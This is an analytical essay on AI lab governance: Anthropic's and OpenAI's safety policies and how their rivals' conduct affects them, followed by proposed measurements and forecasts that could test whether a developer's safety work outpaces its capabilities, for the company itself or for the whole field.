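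In November 2026, METR published an investigation based on internal data and interviews at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

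Anthropic may agree with her. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading. It also cites a claim that Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it. The article is AI-written and relies on other outlets, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording.

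If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it is probably not in either of the situations that require a delay. Amodei wrote in his November essay, as Ortutay reported, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. After Pachocki's September warning about alignment and monitoring at every lab, it would also be difficult to argue that every competitor had a convincing safety case. Neither promise would then apply, and Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until January would be voluntary.

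Crossing the threshold would also strengthen the rules on outside scrutiny. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in the company see the omitted material and comment publicly.

METR's investigation shows how much this could matter, because Anthropic redacted a lot of it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His second reason, that others might speed up, is a sensible concern about the race effect. But it means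 a company can protect the field by withholding the evidence outsiders need to judge the company. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

### OpenAI's two clauses about rivals

OpenAI used field-level reasoning long before Anthropic's policy existed. Its 2018 Charter warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

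OpenAI's clause requires more of a company than anything in Anthropic's appendix. Anthropic might have to delay because of its competitors, but OpenAI would have had to stop competing and help a rival. The reasoning is that the world needs one careful project to succeed and gains nothing from a second one close behind. A company judged only by its own work would have no reason to make such a promise, since helping a rival would not improve its own record.

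OpenAI could easily avoid its promise to help a rival that is close to AGI, because OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values and cares enough about safety. A company in a tight race has a strong incentive to find fault. The clause is also written for a case where a single project pulls ahead. If two rivals were equally close to AGI, OpenAI would have to choose between them, and helping one could make the other go faster.

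The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

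Rivals' conduct can therefore affect OpenAI in opposite ways. Under the Charter, OpenAI would have to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI, while the Framework would let it relax its own safety requirements if a rival had released a dangerous system.

The two companies also limit marginal reasoning differently. Anthropic relies more on procedure, requiring four written analyses and approval by the board and the trust. OpenAI's conditions focus more on the result, since its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. This sets a minimum that Anthropic's marginal-risk rules lack, but the minimum depends on the safeguards of the most careless developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 30. OpenAI could drop to 35 and still satisfy that condition. If every other developer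 followed the same rule, all of them could end up just above 30.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent a drop that large. But each developer applies it only to its own change, so several could each make a change that seems too small to matter.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its original commitments, argued for the new version. He thought that making specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals would work better. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap follows this approach, with public goals against which the company grades itself. The idea is that people will set ambitious goals rather than easy ones if missing a goal doesn't force the company to stop.

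In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Karnofsky's view but argues that it doesn't settle the matter. People had relied on the old promises, he says, so breaking them does harm even if they were unwise. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but thinks it will make others trust Anthropic less and make it harder for labs to coordinate with one another and with governments.

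This criticism works on Anthropic's own terms. If the risk to the whole ecosystem is what matters, the company has to count the damage that a broken promise does to that ecosystem. Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier depends on developers believing one another when they agree to slow down. They have less reason to believe one another if they have just watched the most safety-minded company abandon a promise once competition made it inconvenient. Anthropic could reply that it had warned in version 2 that a rival's behaviour might change its requirements. This helps its case a little, though few people who relied on the headline promise are likely to have planned around the exception.

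Williams and Freund, at GovAI, reached a more mixed verdict. They weighed the safeguards Anthropic kept against the danger that other companies would loosen their commitments too. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't, which makes that danger look greater. The existing safeguards are only a partial answer to him, because they deal with dangers for which Anthropic's two lists already agree, and the lists differ for more powerful future models.

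In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz also complains that the new policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The company revised it four times between February and July. Some changes tightened it. Version 3.2, for example, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 loosened it in one respect, by ending the rule that all regular-clearance staff see the complete Risk Reports. The board has to approve each change after consulting the trust, which makes sudden reversals less likely but doesn't rule them out.

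He also relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's argument that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends for everyone even while it is ahead. The appendix contains a partial answer, since Anthropic promises to hold itself to those standards when it clearly has the lead. But a developer with several close competitors will seldom have a clear lead.

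In his November essay, Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also made a promise that doesn't depend on competitors. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying that the company's restraint had already led to "costly delays", so Anthropic is willing to give up something without waiting for its rivals. The promise to stop resembles the 2023 policy in spirit. But it appears in an essay, which sets no test for when the company should change its mind and gives the board and the trust no role in deciding.

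## What evidence would count against each reading

To test the claim that safety advances faster than capabilities, we first need to know whether the developer meant its own progress or the whole field's. We can learn that from its texts and conduct, but we need measurements to find out whether the claim is true. A fall in a company's own ratio of safety to capabilities progress doesn't show that it had its own ratio in mind. Likewise, even if its documents prove that it meant the whole field, we would still have to measure whether it helped the field.

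### What the developer meant

Some people say which reading they intend. In *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, Haggstrom (2014) explained why he had worked on two projects aimed at AGI, although he thought slower progress would usually be safer. He wrote that what mattered was the ratio of progress on controlling a superintelligence to progress towards AGI. His two papers contained no work on control, so judged by them his own ratio was zero. His defence could be true only on the field-level reading, because he hoped to help by adding one worried researcher to the field and influencing others.

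A company's documents can be nearly as clear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies its rules by the risk to the whole ecosystem. This is strong evidence that the company now thinks about the field, but weaker evidence of what it meant in 2023 when it wrote about accelerating safety work.

A company's conduct can also count against a reading. If the company means its effect on the field, it should estimate how rivals will respond to a model before releasing it, and publish safety methods even when rivals gain most from them. If it means its own work, it should have a target for how much staff or computing power goes to safety. A company that does none of these things probably never decided which reading it meant.

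Support for industry-wide rules is weak evidence for either reading. Companies may want common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, according to Bueno de Mesquita, who studied competition between AI firms (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). A company that cared only about its own safety record would want them too.

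### When the firm-level claim fails

If a developer fixes its categories, unit and period in advance, the firm-level claim fails if the developer's own safety-to-capabilities ratio then stays flat or falls. It also fails if the ratio rises only because the developer relabelled its work.

For example, a developer has 30 safety researchers and 150 capabilities researchers, a ratio of 0.20. A year later it reports 50 safety researchers and 150 capabilities researchers, a ratio of 0.33. But 25 of the 50 are doing work that the developer used to classify as capabilities research. Under the old classification, it has 25 safety researchers and 175 capabilities researchers, and the ratio has fallen to 0.14.

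Real transfers of staff to safety work, like Anthropic's during its training delay, can look the same on an organisation chart as transfers in name only. If a company with 200 safety staff and 800 capabilities staff moved 150 people from capabilities to safety, its ratio of safety to capabilities staff would rise from 0.25 to 0.54. If 50 of them kept doing their old work, the correct figure would be 0.43. An auditor could check by comparing the code they wrote and the computing jobs they ran before and after the move.

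Some work is hard to classify even after an honest transfer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The fixes make a dangerous model harder to steal, but they also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so the sorting rule should specify in advance whether such work counts as safety.

For outsiders to check the claim, a developer would have to disclose:

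- its sorting rule, before the period starts, with examples of borderline projects
- the staff, computing power and money in each category, with mixed projects counted both ways
- every project that changed category, and the ratio under the old rule
- the safety and capabilities tests it chose in advance, with all the results
- relevant work by contractors, subsidiaries and companies that supply it with models

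The developer should also say how large a rise it would consider meaningful, since reclassifying one project could move the ratio from 0.20 to 0.21. Fixing the period in advance stops the developer from reporting only the weeks of a pause, when capabilities work is low and safety work continues.

Some of the necessary records may soon exist, because Anthropic plans to keep logs of its development work. An auditor could use them to see how much computing power each project received. Anthropic's public safety goals are less useful for this purpose because there are no matching goals for capabilities. The company could meet every safety goal while its capabilities advanced twice as fast as before.

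A developer could also track its capabilities by perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a basis for common limits. Companies split up text differently, but this doesn't matter when a company compares only its own models, provided it keeps its method of splitting text and its test text the same. But the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so if OpenAI had measured capabilities by perplexity alone, even modest safety progress would have produced a very large ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress.

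### How much displacement a developer must defend

On the field-level reading, a developer that does proportionally less safety work than the field has to show that others would have done much of its capabilities work anyway. The break-even rule gives the minimum. Let r be the developer's own ratio, b the baseline ratio, u the share of its safety work that others would have done, and R the race effect as a share of its capabilities work. If there is no safety spillover, the displacement d of its capabilities work must satisfy

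> d > 1 − (1 − u)(r/b) + R

| Developer's own ratio compared with the baseline | No race effect | Rivals add 20% of its capabilities work | Rivals add 20%, and others would have done half its safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | more than 0% | more than 20% | more than 70% |
| Half | more than 50% | more than 70% | more than 95% |
| A quarter | more than 75% | more than 95% | impossible |
| A tenth | more than 90% | impossible | impossible |

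"Impossible" means that even 100% displacement would not be enough. Spillover would lower these figures, but the developer would have to show evidence of it too. The developer should publish its estimates before its next release, so that later evidence can contradict them.

### Do rivals speed up after a release?

A developer that claims to have no race effect is predicting that its releases don't change rivals' plans. Researchers could test this with an event study, comparing what rivals do in a fixed window around each release with what they do in ordinary periods.

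*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies this method to share prices. It covers 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek and 36 releases by other developers. In the few days around major releases, the shares most exposed to AI did better than the least exposed. But investors can react in a day, while a rival developer may take months to change its research.

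Rivals' internal schedules would be better evidence. Researchers with access to them could record a rival's planned launch date and safety-testing period just before one of the developer's releases and again a month later. If rivals regularly brought launches forward or cut testing after these releases, but not around randomly chosen dates, the prediction that the releases don't hurry rivals would fail.

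Releases by other developers are the main confounder. On 2 December 2025, news outlets reported that Altman had issued a "Code Red" memo at OpenAI. SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?* recounts that Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. OpenAI was evidently worried about its competitors, but the dates don't show how much of that worry was due to Anthropic.

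ChatGPT provoked a clearer reaction. Besides the alarm at Google, Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes how Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI and Chinese technology companies rushed to build chatbots. But people remember this release because the reaction was so strong, so a fair study also has to include releases that rivals ignored.

The release date may also be the wrong date to study. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competition between AI developers, assumes that a company's internal capabilities become observable only after a lag. A rival that launches three weeks after a release must have trained its model earlier. If its staff had heard about the other model months before the release, as OpenAI's reportedly had about Claude in 2022, it could have sped up before the study's window opened.

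Researchers could instead compare projects that face different amounts of competition. *Racing to Release* (2026) extends work by Hill and Stein, who argue that promising projects attract more competitors and that researchers therefore finish them sooner and less well. It applies their argument to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and many adapt the same popular ones. If developers adapted the most popular models faster and less well, that would be evidence of racing. However, adapting a model costs far less than training a frontier one, so frontier developers might respond differently.

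### Do rivals fill the gap during a pause?

If others would have done most of a developer's capabilities work, rivals should make up for much of it when the developer pauses. To test this, researchers need to estimate how fast the rivals would have advanced without the pause. As a control group, they can use a weighted mix of organisations that the pause doesn't affect and whose combined past progress matches the rivals'.

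Suppose the control group and the rivals both gained 5 points a month before the pause, and the developer gained 2. During the pause, the control group still gains 5 points a month, but the rivals gain 5.8. The rivals have replaced 0.8 of the 2 missing points, or 40%. This figure is displacement minus the race effect, because rivals may take over some of the developer's work but also slow down if they had been racing. The right comparison is therefore the table's "no race effect" column. Lab B, whose own ratio was half the baseline, needed more than 50%, so this result would refute its claim.

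Rivals might even slow down if one lab does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A rule common to all three would lengthen this to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way toward it.

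In the example above, rivals might slow to 4.6 points a month instead of filling the gap, so the pause would hold the field back by more than the developer's own 2 points. Gan's result is a prediction, not evidence, because he chose the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. He also says that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works and need not reinforce one lab's restraint.

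Even a large cut may be hard to detect. In the same model, halving the share of computing power that goes to research extends the time from 18 months to only about 22, because total computing power keeps growing.

The control group is the weakest part of this design, because frontier developers respond to one another and to the same events. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the frontier in August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Developers had no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. A rival that slowed that month might have been responding to that plan rather than to OpenAI's pause.

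OpenAI later disclosed that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). If customers moved to rivals, that suggests the rivals' products could replace OpenAI's, but it doesn't show that the rivals did any extra research. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting the pause as a sacrifice.

Before the results are in, forecasters could estimate the probability that a rival's model reaches a particular score by the end of 2027, and what that probability would have been if Anthropic had started in November. The difference between the two is their estimate of the effect of Anthropic's delay.

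Only the forecast for what actually happens can be scored, but forecasters with a good record on many such questions deserve more trust about the alternative. If a developer gave an 80% chance that rivals would fill the gap by a stated date, and rivals failed to do so in most of several pauses, its claim would look very weak. The main confounder is that rivals can learn bad news from a pause. If Anthropic paused because it had found a danger common to all large models, rivals might slow down for that reason.

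Forecasts need dates late enough for effects to appear. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites Yahoo Finance's view that if the delay continues past January, its effects could appear in the second half of 2027. A study that stopped in March would probably find no effects.

### Did others gain any safety?

A developer that claims safety spillover predicts that rivals will adopt safety practices they would otherwise have lacked. Researchers could test this by comparing practices the developer introduced with similar ones that outsiders had proposed but no frontier developer had yet tried. A count of adoptions alone wouldn't show whether rivals would have adopted the practices anyway. Suppose rivals adopt six out of ten of the developer's practices within two years, and five out of ten of the others. The developer's example then explains about one of those six adoptions. If the two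 rates were equal, the spillover claim would fail for those practices.

New laws are a confounder, because rivals may adopt a practice to prepare for them. The developer may also introduce the cheapest practices first, which rivals would probably have adopted anyway. The two groups of practices should therefore be similar in cost and legal backing. Researchers also have to check whether rivals use the practices they announce, since some may never be put into effect.

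The developer may also claim that its safety results needed a frontier model. Independent teams could test this by trying to reproduce them with models at least a year older. If they succeeded, that part of the case for building frontier models would fail. The analysis of 521 safety papers and posts found few results that needed frontier models, but a language model made those judgements from the text, and repeating the experiments would give stronger evidence.

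Hindsight is the main confounder. Once a team knows a behaviour exists, it may get an old model to show it, even though nobody would have thought to look for it before. So the teams should receive the original research question without the answer. If they fail, that doesn't show this developer had to build its newer model. They would also have to fail with a rival's frontier model, assuming they could get enough access to it.

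### Baselines chosen afterwards

None of these tests can refute a developer's claim to have helped the field if the developer chooses its baseline after seeing the result, because it can always choose one slightly worse than what happened. If the field's ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.12, the developer could say it would have reached only 0.11 without its work. If the ratio fell to 0.05 instead, the developer could say it would have fallen to 0.04.

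A developer can explain away its rivals' behaviour just as easily. If they match its new model quickly, it can say they were about to build it anyway, and if they take a long time, it can say a careful company is safely in the lead. Either explanation could be right, but the developer should have to say beforehand which result it expects.

Christiano's claim that others would have developed human-feedback training is a milder case. In a reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that if people hadn't adopted the method, it would most likely be because cruder alternatives worked just as well. His view that the work was replaceable could therefore be right whether or not others used human feedback. But he ruled out the possibility that nobody would even have tried, so evidence that rival labs ignored the problem would count against him.

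A company can fix part of a baseline in advance, as Anthropic does in its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold refers to the fastest past pace sustained over at least three model generations. But it also refers to the pace Anthropic would otherwise "expect", which is easier to adjust later unless the company writes it down first.

To test the field-level claim, a developer could write a forecast of its rivals' progress with and without its next release, give it to an outside body, and publish it a year later. The developer should specify in the forecast which result would change its mind. Anthropic already has to compare itself with competitors when it relies on marginal risk, so it could add such a forecast to the reports containing that comparison.

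Critics should do the same. If they say that any safety improvement would have been larger without Anthropic, and any acceleration smaller, no result can refute their claim either.

### Bostrom's warning about "second-guessing"

A developer can also defend a harmful act by pointing to the reaction it expects to provoke. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sets out such an argument from Eric Drexler's writing on molecular nanotechnology. The argument is that a very dangerous technology requires a long period of serious preparation. People will prepare only when they take the technology seriously, which will happen only when a large research effort is under way. An early effort starts with poorer tools, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time to prepare, and so the argument concludes that the research should begin at once.

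The argument that a technology's danger is a reason to develop it sooner, rather than to stop, depends heavily on when people would otherwise have begun to prepare. Suppose an effort that starts now alarms people after two years and succeeds after 20, leaving them 18 years to prepare. An effort that starts in ten years would succeed in year 22. If people again began preparing two years after it started, they would have ten years. But if they would have begun in year 3 anyway, they would have 19 years, one more than the early effort gives them.

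Bostrom gives this as an example of what he calls second-guessing arguments, in which someone assumes other people are irrational and tries to use their biases to get a better response than an honest case would. A related argument is that small catastrophes are welcome because they might frighten people into preventing large ones. He says he isn't endorsing these arguments, and he doubts that anyone can predict how the public will react to a message over many years. He also sees a moral case against such tactics, because "trying to outwit one another looks like a zero-sum game" and makes it harder to know what others really think.

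Haggstrom, who quotes these passages, noticed that he could use Drexler's argument to defend his own AGI research, and felt very uneasy about it. He wrote that if everyone says only what is strategically useful, people will no longer be able to tell what anyone believes.

An AI developer might similarly argue that releasing an alarming model will prompt regulators to act. To make this testable, the developer would have to say which governments will act, what they will do and by when. Otherwise, if the only reaction is that rivals speed up, it can say that the public wasn't alarmed enough and release something stronger. It should count both new laws and faster rivals as effects of the release.

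### Effects that nobody can measure

A developer could reply that the most important effects may be impossible to measure. It might persuade a government to act in a single conversation, or be the only careful company at the frontier during a crisis. A study of 30 releases would miss both, although either could matter more than everything the study measured.

This is a good reason not to treat a weak or missing result as proof that a developer has no effect, whether beneficial or harmful. A release might persuade one reckless investor to fund a new lab, and the study would miss that too. For a related reason, the commenter who guessed that Anthropic had brought transformative AI three to five months closer distrusted the claim that others would have done the same work anyway. He thought it assumed too much certainty about side effects that are hard to calculate.

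A developer that can't measure its effect may still believe it is helping, but it should present this as a judgement and give a range. If it thinks it has changed the field's ratio by between −0.02 and +0.03, it can't honestly claim to have raised the ratio.

Bostrom suggests that when the distant future is so uncertain, people can choose the action with the best fairly predictable near-term effects and treat what happens later as a random walk, equally likely to go either way. This would be awkward for a frontier developer whose releases speed up rivals soon but are supposed to improve safety much later. The developer could object that the later effects aren't random, but then it has to explain what makes them predictable.

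The table shows what various results would mean for each claim, assuming that the researchers had dealt with the main confounders.

| Observation | Firm-level claim | Field-level claim |
|---|---|---|
| Own ratio stays flat or falls under rules fixed in advance | Fails for that period | Could still be true if displacement is high |
| Own ratio rises only because of relabelling | Fails | No evidence either way |
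| Own ratio rises under the old labels and with mixed projects counted either way | Holds for the measure used | Weak support, because rivals' response is unknown |
| Rivals bring launches forward after the developer's releases | No bearing | Evidence against, because the developer must defend more displacement |
| Rivals replace more than the break-even share of its work during a long pause | No bearing | Evidence for, if its estimate of added safety is right |
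| Rivals slow down when it pauses | No bearing | Evidence against displacement, and a sign that its restraint helps |
| Rivals adopt its safety practices no more often than similar ones it didn't introduce | No bearing | No evidence of spillover from those practices |
| Independent teams get its safety results from older models | The results still count as its safety work | Weakens its case for building frontier models |
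| It chooses its baseline after seeing the outcome | No bearing | Untested |
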